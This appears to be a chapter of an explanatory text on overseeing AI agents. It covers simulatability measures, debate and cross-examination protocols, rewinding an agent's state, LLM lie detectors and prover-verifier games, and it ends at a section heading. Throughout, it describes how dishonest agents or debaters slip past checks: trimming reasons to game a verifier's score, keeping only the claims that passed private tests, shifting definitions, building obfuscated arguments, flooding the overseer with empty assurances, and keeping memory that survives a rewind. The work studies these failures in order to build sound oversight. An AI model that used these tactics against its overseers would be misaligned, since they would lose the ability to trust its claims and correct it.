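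An overseer that rejects work after one wrong prediction would reject many honest agents. If an agent gets the direction right 82% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of getting five in a row right. The overseer should ask for predictions that an agent with a correct claim would almost always get right, such as how long a sorting routine will take on a longer list.

### Measuring what an explanation predicts

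*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do on changed inputs. The observer can be a person or another model. Researchers usually measure it by having the observer predict the model's answers with and without the explanation, and subtracting:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains that the patient's age and chest pain outweigh a normal blood pressure. Without seeing the explanation, an observer correctly predicts the model's decisions on 70 of 100 similar patients. After reading it, the observer corrects 12 of the 30 mistakes but gets 3 of the other predictions wrong, which brings the total to 79. The explanation has improved the observer's accuracy by nine percentage points. A score of 79 would overstate the explanation's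 effect, because it includes predictions the observer could make without it.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also divide the gain by the largest possible gain, which here gives 9/30, or 30%. This makes observers of different ability easier to compare. An observer who improves from 94% to 97% gains only three points but eliminates half of the errors.

### What explanations added in four experiments

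In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth tested whether 28 people could predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The researchers wrote or generated seven follow-ups to each of 50 questions, and participants made predictions before and after reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Two language models also served as observers in a larger version of the test.

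Mayne and colleagues studied 18 models making decisions about records such as patient or employee profiles. Five models, some of them among the 18, had to predict what each decision would be if one or two facts in the record changed.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. Three small models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted the models' answers to a different question about the same passage. The explanations included step-by-step reasoning, justifications written after the answer, and the sentences or single words that most influenced the answer.

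Karvonen and colleagues' August study used unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts. An investigating model edited each prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred. Observers then read the conversation and judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

| Experiment | Observer | Gain from the explanation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
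| Follow-up questions (Hong and Roth, January) | 28 people | 2 |
| Follow-up questions (Hong and Roth, January) | Language models | About 15 for the stronger, 31 for the weaker |
| Altered records (Mayne and colleagues) | Five language models | 3.8 to 10.8 |
| Another question, step-by-step reasoning (Hong and Roth, June) | GPT-5-mini | 18 to 24 |
| Another question, later justification (Hong and Roth, June) | GPT-5-mini | 3 to 4 |
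| Another question, most influential word (Hong and Roth, June) | GPT-5-mini | −1 to 1 |
| Edited prompts (Karvonen and colleagues) | Five language models | None |

The explanations raised the accuracy of people's predictions only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An overseer would be worse off if explanations affected it in the same way.

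The language models may have gained more partly because they could decline to guess. Without an explanation, the weaker model scored 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no follow-up, which is worse than random guessing, so some of its gain probably came from attempting more questions. The language models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, which makes them poor substitutes for human observers.

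### Why the results differ

An observer can often predict a model's answer by working out the correct answer. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested for this by selecting equal numbers of cases that a model had classified correctly and incorrectly. An observer who always gave the correct answer would match the model half the time. On several datasets, language models acting as observers predicted its answers more than 70% of the time knowing only the names of the categories, so they must have shared many of the model's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

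In one test, the model had to classify biographies as those of dentists, physicians or surgeons. In one explanation, words about teeth and dental qualifications counted towards "dentist", while in another, words about professors and scholarship counted against it. Observers scored 71.2% with either explanation. When the researchers replaced the profession names with numbers, observers could no longer rely on what they knew about dentists. However, the most successful explanation only revealed which number stood for which profession, and contained no information about how the model made its decisions.

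Something similar may explain much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning in the June study. Reasoning by Llama-3-8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18. Another model's reasoning therefore provided about three-quarters of the benefit, which suggests that the observer mostly learned about the passage from the reasoning, for example that the passage did not contain the answer.

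Mayne and colleagues guarded against this by comparing each model's explanation with explanations from other models that had made the same decision. The model's own explanation was more useful, even when the other models were stronger, so it probably conveyed something about the model itself. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a different test. They trained two models on the same data about the first model, and the first was no better than the second at predicting the first model's behaviour.

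These two studies probably disagree mainly because they used different types of task, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A patient record has a handful of named facts, and an explanation can include the ones that affected the answer. In a long conversation, the model's answer might depend on the order of a list or the name of a variable, which may never appear in its explanation.

Even with simple records, 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one of Mayne and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

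### Training models to explain themselves

Simulatability can also serve as a reward. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. The model reasons and answers, and a second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the answer would have been without the cue. Training reinforces reasoning that leads to correct predictions. If the reasoning misleads the second model, the first model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it. The first model may still follow the cue, as long as it says so in its reasoning.

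The score combines the share of cue-driven answers that the observer catches with the share of other answers that it correctly clears. Training raised this score by about 35 points. On a set of logic questions, the observer caught 87% of the cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

These gains were narrow. When Hase and Potts used varied follow-up questions instead of cues, training improved the observer's accuracy by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, that improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict without its reasoning. Training on cues did not help with the varied questions, nor did training on the varied questions help with cues. Training on cues also helped little with cues that argued *against* an answer, where the score rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one. The models may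 have learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than influences in general.

Karvonen and colleagues tried two kinds of training on their more varied cases. In one, models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did by reading the same conversations.

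In the other, models learned to write full explanations that cited the edits supporting them. These explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models confidently described specific edits and their effects, but were often wrong. A strong observer could already predict fairly well from the conversation alone, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to make its predictions worse.

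An admission that something influenced an answer can be weak evidence, because a model may make it whether or not it is true. When a user had stated an opinion, the smaller of the two trained models attributed its answer to that opinion 84% of the time when the opinion had changed the answer and 82% of the time when it had made almost no difference. The larger model distinguished the two cases better, at 61% and 31%. An overseer who only counted admissions would have preferred the smaller model because it made more of them.

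### When the agent can try the check first

Training may also teach an agent to pass the check without giving better explanations. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) studied an agent that designs machine-learning programs and gives reasons for its choices. If the agent says a feature of the data is important, their system removes the feature, retrains the program and measures how far its accuracy falls. In the simplest version, the agent's score is the average fall across all its reasons.

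Suppose the agent gives eight reasons. Testing each of the first four lowers accuracy by two points, and testing the other four makes no difference, so the score, which is the average drop, is one point. If the agent leaves out the four reasons that made no difference, the score doubles, though the program is the same. Giving only one of the good reasons would also score two points, but the overseer would learn much less.

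The agent did not discover this trick, even when the researchers made the score count for far more than the differences in accuracy between programs. But the feedback it received never included the number of reasons, and no run had more than 38 proposals. When Lee and colleagues explained the scoring and told the agent to give fewer reasons, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of the six tasks. The agent might have found the trick itself with a longer search or better feedback.

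In another experiment, the agent could test up to four feature removals before submitting each proposal. On a task about credit risk, the share of its tested reasons that passed rose from 40% to 50%, but the score on data reserved for the final evaluation fell by about half. The agent seems to have kept the reasons that passed on the data it could test, whether or not they held more generally. Scores also fell by half or more on two other tasks. However, each task had only three runs, and the scores varied widely. A quirk in how the system scores small programs may explain part of the decline.

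Each private trial gives the agent another chance to find a false claim that passes, as does each resubmission of rejected work, so the danger exists regardless of these results. An overseer should therefore keep the test cases hidden until the agent has committed to its claims, and record how many claims the agent makes as well as how many pass.

### Choosing the changed cases

As with test inputs, the overseer should choose the changes, or draw them at random from a list that the agent cannot influence. Mayne and colleagues describe three ways in which researchers have chosen badly:

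- Changing only one thing at a time misses how several factors combine.
- Inserting random words, or letting a model edit freely, can produce irrelevant or impossible cases, such as patients whose medical details contradict one another.
- Moving too far from the original tests what the model knows. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more grams. Nobody can tell from this whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

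Mayne and colleagues instead use real records that differ from the original in at most two facts, and include a mix of outcomes.

The mix of edits matters because some predictions are too easy to count as evidence. If 90% of edits leave a model's behaviour unchanged, an agent that always predicts "no change" will be right 90% of the time without understanding the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues therefore chose edits so that about half changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and the rest changed it by at most 15. Even with this balance, an outside observer that had read only the conversation judged about 73% of the edits correctly on one model's cases.

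That 73% is a better benchmark than 50%. An agent that guesses as well as the outside observer has about a 4% chance of getting ten independent predictions right in a row. This estimate doesn't guarantee a limit on false passes, because 73% is an average and some agents may guess better. Even an honest agent that gets each prediction right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting all ten right.

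The overseer can learn more from each case if it chooses changes for which rival explanations predict different results. Moving *Phineas and Ferb* to the end of the list distinguishes an explanation based on popularity from one based on position. Asking for a longer story does not, so an agent with the wrong explanation would pass that test every time. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the model gets wrong, because an observer cannot predict the model's answers in those cases just by knowing the correct answers.

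Chance can also make a change appear to matter. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If a behaviour occurs in 26 of 30 responses, a single rerun on the same input will miss it 13% of the time. The overseer should run both versions several times and ask the agent to predict a rate. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), which trains a separate model to make such forecasts, runs each version ten times.

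### Predictable mistakes

A model can be predictable and still be wrong. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from zero to one less than "max", then adds "min". Given 10 and 2, it returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

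Suppose an agent had given Gemma's answer and then correctly predicted the effect of the new names. The prediction would be good evidence that the agent knew what influenced its answer, but the answer would still be wrong. Similarly, in Hase and Potts' experiments, a trained model that admits to following the user's opinion becomes easier to predict, but its answer is no more likely to be right.

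To check the answer itself, the overseer needs a prediction about the function. If the range is 2 to 9, no call will return 10 or 11. In fact a fifth of calls do, so there is only about a 1% chance that 20 calls would all return values within the claimed range. The overseer can run this test without understanding the code, but it needs a reason to suspect the range. The agent's admission that the names had influenced its answer would provide one.

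## Cross-examination and consistency

An overseer can check a claim about what a function returns by running the function. For many other claims, no such test exists, or none that is practical for the overseer to run, so it cannot check the agent's answers directly. But it can still compare them with each other. If two answers conflict, at least one is false, even if the overseer cannot tell which. Lawyers rely on this when they *cross-examine* a witness, asking questions meant to commit the witness to specific statements and bring out contradictions.

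In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried to find rules that would let a judge get correct answers from experts who knew more than the judge. People played all the parts. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

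Free-form debate fell well short of this, even with bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question. When asked an awkward question, the dishonest debater would ignore it, pretend not to understand it, call it badly specified, or reply with a new question. A dishonest debater who spoke first could also break the problem down misleadingly and then fill in the pieces with true statements, which left the honest debater attacking details. Judges lost track of which objections still stood.

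The team therefore had each debater support an answer with a few subclaims. The opponent objected to one of them, and the debate continued on that subclaim alone until it was narrow enough for the judge to settle. This made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but they could still shift the meaning of a word during the debate.

### Primes "between" 0 and 10

The four prime numbers up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose a debater says there are five, and supports this with two subclaims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent attacks the first subclaim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent attacks the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Either defence sounds fine by itself, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

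| What "between" includes | Three primes between 0 and 5? | Two primes between 5 and 10? | Do the two counts add up to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both end points | True | True | No, 5 counts twice |
| Only the upper end point | True | False, only 7 | Yes |
| Only the lower end point | False, only 2 and 3 | True | Yes |
| Neither end point | False, only 2 and 3 | False, only 7 | No, 5 is missing |

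The argument fails on every reading, but the debater does not have to choose a reading until the attack has come.

If only one word is ambiguous, the opponent can ask what it means, but there were many ambiguous words in the physics debates. In one, a debater argued that water would spill from a tub when air escaped from a floating iceberg. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the remaining ice when defending the claim that its displacement would increase, but the ice and the air together when defending the claim that the water would spill. "Displacement" also had several meanings. The debaters had about 250 characters for a claim, so they could not define every term, and the judge could not penalise vagueness because the honest debater was vague too.

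### Questioning an earlier copy

To address this, the team let a debater question a copy of the opponent from a chosen earlier point in the debate. The copy has not seen which subclaim is under attack, so it cannot choose whichever meaning helps it. If it says that "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and at most 10, the honest debater attacks the second subclaim. If it includes both end points, the honest debater attacks the addition. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater quotes the conflicting answers to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it.

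Cross-examination can help even when it exposes no contradiction. If a dishonest debater answers consistently, those answers establish what the claim means, and the honest debater can then challenge the part that is false. This also works when an overseer questions a single agent. Suppose the agent says a new sorting routine produces "the same output", and the overseer asks what that means. If the agent answers that equal records keep their original order, the overseer can test that claim.

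Since nobody can copy a person, the OpenAI team had debaters replay part of the debate instead. When an answer surprised the opponent, the two debaters went back to the round in question, the one who had given the answer committed to a definition, and they continued from there. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could keep asking to go back. The team also sketched a version for pairs, in which one partner leaves the room and later defines the disputed term from the other's notes. The challenger's partner would then have to tell the two definitions apart, but a team that expected to lose could challenge anyway and win half the time by guessing.

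### What cross-examination adds in theory

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (polynomial in the size of the problem), however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves. The original theory of debate, from 2018, showed that a judge with little time can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching two debaters of unlimited ability. Ordinary debate cannot go further because the whole exchange has to be short enough for the judge to read. A computer with enough memory to hold one such exchange could find the winner by trying every possible line of argument.

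Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems where every correct "yes" has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long. Suppose the debate is about the result of a computation with 2^50 (about a quadrillion) steps, and the computer's memory at any one step is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater gives a false result. The honest debater wants to find the mistake by asking for the state of the memory at the midpoint, deciding which half is wrong, and repeating the process on that half. In ordinary debate, the dishonest debater can give a vague description of the midpoint and later interpret it to suit whichever half is under attack.

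With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask an early copy of its opponent for any single bit of the memory at any step. Because the copy has no access to anything that happened after it was made, its answers work like a complete record written before the debate began. If the record leads from the right starting point to a false result, two neighbouring entries must be inconsistent. The honest debater can find them by halving the search range fifty times, and the judge then needs to read only the few bits involved in that step.

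The proof assumes that both debaters can compute anything and that each knows whatever the other knows, but neither assumption is true of real systems.

### Rewinding a single agent

Debate also needs one debater to be honest. The October 2026 protocol of Guan and colleagues applies the same idea to a single agent that may be lying, with no opponent to help the overseer. It relies on the overseer being able to save the agent's state and restore it later, which is often possible because the overseer controls the computer the agent runs on.

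The overseer could save the coding agent's state when the agent declares the new sorting routine safe. It could then ask how the new routine treats two customers with the same surname, how the old routine treated them, and what the tests covered, restoring the saved state before each new question. The agent answers each question without having seen the others, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit together.

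The formal protocol handles robust computations, those whose result changes only if more than a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

1. The agent carries out the task and works out an encoded record of every oracle answer and every intermediate step. It does not send the record.
2. The overseer saves the agent's state at that moment.
3. To read one symbol of the record, the overseer restores the saved state and asks for that symbol. It restores the state again before asking for the next.
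4. The encoding spreads any error widely, so from a few symbols the overseer can check that the record describes a valid computation with the claimed result.
5. The overseer picks some of the oracle questions at random, reads the recorded answers and puts the same questions to the oracle.

A dishonest agent that invents each symbol when asked does no better than one that wrote the whole record down beforehand, because its reply can depend only on which symbol the overseer wants. The rewinding holds the agent to its record, as a cryptographic fingerprint does in Chen and colleagues' protocol, and the guarantee here covers agents with unlimited computing power.

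Dropping the cryptography also saves time. The agent produced its proof 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock, a state-of-the-art proof system, on a computation with no oracle. It had no fingerprints to compute and could leave parts of the record unfinished until the overseer asked for them. It could also work to a lower security standard, because a cheating agent gets one attempt that the overseer observes, whereas someone attacking Flock can retry in private. In the largest oracle experiment, the overseer needed 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 16 milliseconds to do the whole computation itself. The agent took about 60 times as long as the plain computation.

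The oracle experiment demonstrates the protocol's efficiency more than its value for oversight. The task was to take a majority vote among a simple classifier's guesses about a handwritten digit, each based on six pixels. Guan and colleagues point out that the overseer could have estimated the vote without an agent by sampling about as many guesses as it asked questions. They also selected images for which the vote was fairly lopsided. A false result typically required about 31% of the oracle's answers to be wrong, so about 76 questions were enough. The protocol would be needed for computations that do more with the answers than take a majority vote, or that choose later questions based on earlier answers.

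For real agents, the hardest condition to meet is that restoring the agent to an earlier state must erase everything it has learned since. The guarantee fails if the agent has any storage that the overseer does not rewind. For example, the agent could save the questions so far on a shared drive or send them in a message it can read later. The overseer would have to restore the agent's files and source of random numbers along with the model, and cut off every outside connection. This is practical for a model in a closed test environment, but much less practical for an agent that has spent a week working in a company's systems.

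### Examinations by language models

Language models began cross-examining one another in 2023. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, had one model check a factual claim made by another, or by a second copy of itself, in three stages:

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions, which the other model answers one at a time.
2. The examiner reads the answers and asks follow-up questions, for at most five turns.
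3. The examiner declares the claim correct or incorrect.

In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked it who the god of marriage was, the model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the original claim.

The researchers tested the method on four sets of general-knowledge questions. When ChatGPT examined each of its own claims three times and the majority verdict decided, it caught 76% to 84% of the false claims, and 82% to 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking the model whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of the false claims.

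The value of the follow-up questions is less clear. Cohen and colleagues report that, with GPT-3, leaving them out lowered the combined score for accuracy and coverage by up to ten points compared with a majority vote over three examinations. Compared with a single examination that included follow-ups, the drop was only 0.2 to 3.9 points, so much of the apparent benefit may have come from examining each claim three times.

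Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, tried to detect lies by asking questions unrelated to the claim. After a model made a statement, they asked it 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation after each one, much as the rewinding protocol does. Some questions were about lying, some were about simple facts, and some were nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" A simple statistical classifier then used the answers to estimate whether the original statement was a lie, meaning a false answer to a question that the model normally gets right.

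The researchers trained this detector only on GPT-3.5, which they had instructed to lie or to tell the truth. They measured how often it gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored above 0.99 on new topics. In role-playing scenarios where the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog, it scored 0.76. When the model gave a wrong answer to agree with the user, the detector scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Using the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of its answers raised this to 0.74.

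The detector seems to pick up a model's readiness to keep lying. Its scores closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers, and it could miss a lie if the model had been told to answer truthfully from then on. It also reacted little when the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answer with a wrong one, so an overseer using such a detector would miss honest mistakes. Because nobody knows why nonsense questions work, there is no way to put an upper limit on how often a false claim would pass, especially if the agent has practised against the same 48 questions.

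### Consistent falsehoods, inconsistent truths

Cross-examination fails to expose a false claim when the agent's other answers agree with it. In a sample of 96 examinations, Cohen and colleagues found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the other model had also given false answers during questioning. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, then repeated this under questioning and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges at each. The model's answers were consistent with each other because they described a cube. The examiner needed an outside fact to detect the error, and a copy of the same model is a poor source for one.

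An agent that is sincerely mistaken can give consistent answers without effort, and a lying agent can do so by preparing a story. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 stayed consistent with its lies in more than 80% of follow-up questions without being instructed to. Rewinding stops an agent from adjusting its story to the questions, but it does not help much against an agent that settled on one false story before the questioning, because that agent can repeat the story from every saved state. The last step of Guan and colleagues' protocol catches such an agent, because the overseer compares its record with the oracle.

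Honest people contradict themselves. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) interrogated language models playing individual people, which researchers use in place of human volunteers. An automated questioner asked each persona ten questions about its life, then 40 follow-ups that built on earlier answers. It looked up named places and institutions on the web and repeated the first ten questions at the end. For comparison, the researchers put 63 real people through the same interrogation.

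A model judged that, on average, 6% of the people's answers contradicted something they had said before, or about three contradictions per session. If contradictions occurred independently, an overseer that rejected people at their first contradiction would clear only about one honest person in 20. Some people also lost marks in the final stage for replying that they had already answered the question.

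Five of the eight groups of persona agents contradicted themselves less often than the people did, because many of their answers contained little to contradict. Consistent LLM avoided contradiction in 96% of its answers but gave a substantive reply to only 20% of the questions. Kim and colleagues therefore combine the two rates so that a low score on either lowers the combined score. People scored 0.90 on this measure, and no group of agents scored above 0.81. An overseer that counts contradictions needs a similar correction, or it will favour agents that, like the dishonest debaters in 2019, avoid committing themselves.

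Longer questioning revealed contradictions that comparing answers two at a time would miss. One persona named its spouse, later said that a person of that name had died in 2004, and later still gave 2018 as the date on its marriage certificate. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot.

Cohen and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much a consistency check helps an overseer. On PopQA, ChatGPT caught 84% of the false claims, and the published rates imply that it also rejected about 15% of the true ones. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and the same rates apply. Out of 100 claims, the examiner would reject about eight false ones and 13 or 14 true ones, and accept one or two false ones. An accepted claim would be about 98% likely to be true, up from 90% before the check, but a rejected claim would still be more likely true than false. When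 an agent is usually right, an inconsistency is therefore better treated as a reason to look more closely than as grounds for rejection.

### Flaws that nobody can find

As the OpenAI team improved its rules, it ran into a harder problem. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew must contain a mistake, though neither could find it. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

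The standard illustration uses prime numbers. Let *x* be the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and neither debater can find them. The dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime, divides the numbers below it into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one range does, but not which, and has to pick one to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and so on. The honest debater will almost certainly end up disputing a tiny range that contains no factor, and lose.

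Cross-examination cannot expose this, because the dishonest debater has no hidden knowledge to reveal and can answer every question consistently. The NEXP result does not help either, because it assumes debaters of unlimited ability, who could factor *x*.

A judge might learn to distrust this trick with ranges of numbers, but the team found that people could build similar arguments for all the physics questions it was using. In an earlier debate about water squirting from pipes, a researcher playing both sides was fairly sure that an argument from Bernoulli's principle was wrong but could not find the faulty step. The judge cannot reject a long argument just because a debater says it must contain a mistake, since correct arguments are often long too and a dishonest debater can always say the same about them. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument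 in which every step anyone checks is fine.

The team concluded that debate could be trusted when an argument is either short enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough that only many flaws could make it fail. They believed many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind.

It is uncertain how often obfuscation would arise with AI debaters. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in its arguments. Irving, who helped propose AI debate, has written that later oversight experiments were too underpowered to detect the problem. Good results in those experiments are therefore weak evidence that obfuscation is rare.

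### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, changes who has to find the flaw in an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a corrected version. One AI, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. A second AI, the *estimator*, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a person decides whether the remaining claim is true.

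If exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, the estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 90% while remaining certain that one of them is false, so it does not have to accept the argument as a whole. Suppose for simplicity that a person can judge the ranges directly. The prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten it is right and gains 0.1, the difference between 1 and 0.9. One time in ten the range contains the factor, and the prover loses 0.9. On average it gains nothing, so a prover that does not know which subclaim is false cannot profit from hiding the flaw.

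In a longer debate, nobody judges the early subclaims directly. The prover instead earns rewards by predicting how the estimator's figures will change from one round to the next. The possible rewards grow each round, so an honest prover that catches the estimator late in the debate more than recovers its earlier losses.

This protection also makes it harder to penalize a dishonest estimator. Suppose the prover has a *correct* argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true. A dishonest estimator can again give each of them 90% and insist that one is false. The honest prover picks any subclaim, says that 90% is too low, and gains just 0.1, although the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion. If that subclaim also depends on ten others, the estimator can spread its error again and be off by only 0.01. An honest estimator would give the same figures for the obfuscated argument,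 so no reward based on them can treat the two cases differently.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times ε. If a conclusion requires all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did, ρ is 4. The smaller ρ is, the sooner training can reward honesty. With five levels of argument, getting a useful signal takes on the order of 4^5, or about 1,000, debates when ρ is 4, but 10^5, or 100,000, when ρ is 10.

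If an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a correct claim, which makes it incomplete, but it remains sound because a dishonest prover still gains nothing on average. It suits empirical and legal questions, where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, better than mathematics, where one wrong step invalidates a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts. For a large software change, the prover would need enough tests to make the whole case convincing even if the estimator doubts each test a little. If one overlooked line could break the program, there may be no stable argument for it.

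An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three of the paper's present authors found and fixed the error. Under the corrected theorem, rewards favour correct answers on average over many questions, but the verdict on any one question may still be wrong.

The theorem also requires an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover, so a weak overseer would need an assistant about as capable as the agent under review. The extra power required depends heavily on the number of subclaims per round, because the bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion when *q* is ten. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Nobody could run the procedure that constructs it, because it needs the true answers at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to experiments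 to determine whether ordinary training would find an equally good estimator.

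## Training the overseer against an agent that tries to mislead it

An overseer knows what to ask about a matrix product because someone has already found a question that will probably expose a false claim. For most kinds of work, nobody has found such a question. The overseer might discover one if it trains against an agent that tries to get false claims accepted, on cases where the researchers know the right answer.

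This training is a game between two models. The agent sees a case and argues for accepting the claim, and its reward grows with the overseer's willingness to accept. The overseer is rewarded for giving a verdict that matches the known answer. A correct verdict benefits both models when the claim is true, so the agent gains by making the truth easy to check, but when the claim is false, the agent gains by finding whatever the overseer overlooks. Over many cases, the overseer should learn to rely on evidence that only an agent with a true claim can provide.

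*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game in its simplest form. The agent sends one message, and the overseer gives a probability *q* that the answer is yes. Training tries to minimize each player's loss. The overseer's loss is −log *q* when the answer is yes and −log(1 − *q*) when it is no, so an overseer that is 90% sure has a loss of about 0.1 if it is right and 2.3 if it is wrong. The agent's loss is −log *q* in both cases, so training pushes it to convince the overseer that the answer is yes even when it is no.

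### Who commits first

Whether the overseer learns anything useful depends on which player fixes its strategy first. A strategy is a rule for handling every case, such as the one encoded in a trained network's weights. Whichever player fixes its strategy first, the agent should still commit to its claim in each review before the overseer chooses a check.

Anil and colleagues study the question with a toy problem, which three messages are enough to illustrate. Half of all claims are true. The agent knows which, and the overseer sees only the agent's message:

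- a proof, which the agent can send only if the claim is true
- a counterexample, which it can send only if the claim is false
- an empty assurance, which it can send at any time

Suppose the overseer commits first to accepting only proofs. The agent's best response is to send a proof whenever it has one. When the claim is false, no message will help the agent, so every verdict is right. If the overseer also accepted assurances, the agent would send one with every false claim, and half the verdicts would be wrong. An overseer that anticipates the agent's response will therefore insist on proofs.

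If the agent commits to a strategy first and the overseer adapts, the agent does best by withholding even the proofs it has. If it sends proofs with true claims and assurances with false ones, the overseer learns that claims with assurances are false. Once the overseer gives those claims only a 1% chance of being true, the agent loses nothing on true claims but 4.6 on each false one, an average of 2.3 per claim. If the agent instead sends an assurance every time, the overseer learns nothing and can do no better than giving each claim a 50% chance, so the agent loses only 0.69 per claim. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much material that people cannot tell what is true.

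If the agent and overseer choose their strategies at the same time, the natural outcome to look for is an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. In one equilibrium, the agent sends proofs and the overseer accepts only proofs. In another, which is useless, the agent always sends assurances and the overseer answers 50% to everything. Neither gains by switching alone, because the overseer would ignore any proof the agent sent, and the agent sends no proofs for the overseer to trust.

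Anil and colleagues proved that, in the toy problem, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps, reaches the good equilibrium rather than the useless one if the agent starts out sending each available message at least occasionally. Proofs arrive only with true claims, so the overseer learns to rely on them, which rewards the agent for sending more.

When the players see the case also matters. An overseer that sees a true claim before choosing its strategy can choose "always answer yes" and be right without learning to check anything. There are eight orders of play, counting the possible times for revealing the case. Only three have a sound and complete way of checking as an equilibrium, and in all three the overseer commits to its strategy before seeing the case. If a sound and complete check exists, every equilibrium is sound and complete when the overseer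 commits before the agent, but some are not when the two commit together.

Training an overseer to commit to a strategy first takes a lot of computation, because every adjustment to the overseer requires working out the agent's best response. Anil and colleagues instead updated the overseer and the agent in turn. To test whether the overseer's final strategy would have been a good one to commit to, they then froze the overseer, trained the agent further against it, and searched directly for messages it would accept.

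One task was to identify the colour of a plus sign in a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares. The overseer could examine only part of the grid, and the agent suggested where to look. The agent learned to point to the plus when its claim about the colour was true, and to the most convincing patch it could find when the claim was false. The frozen overseer rejected nearly all false claims, even after further attacks. An overseer trained with an agent that was always helpful accepted all of them, because its training included no misleading messages and so did not teach it to check.

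### An overseer that asks
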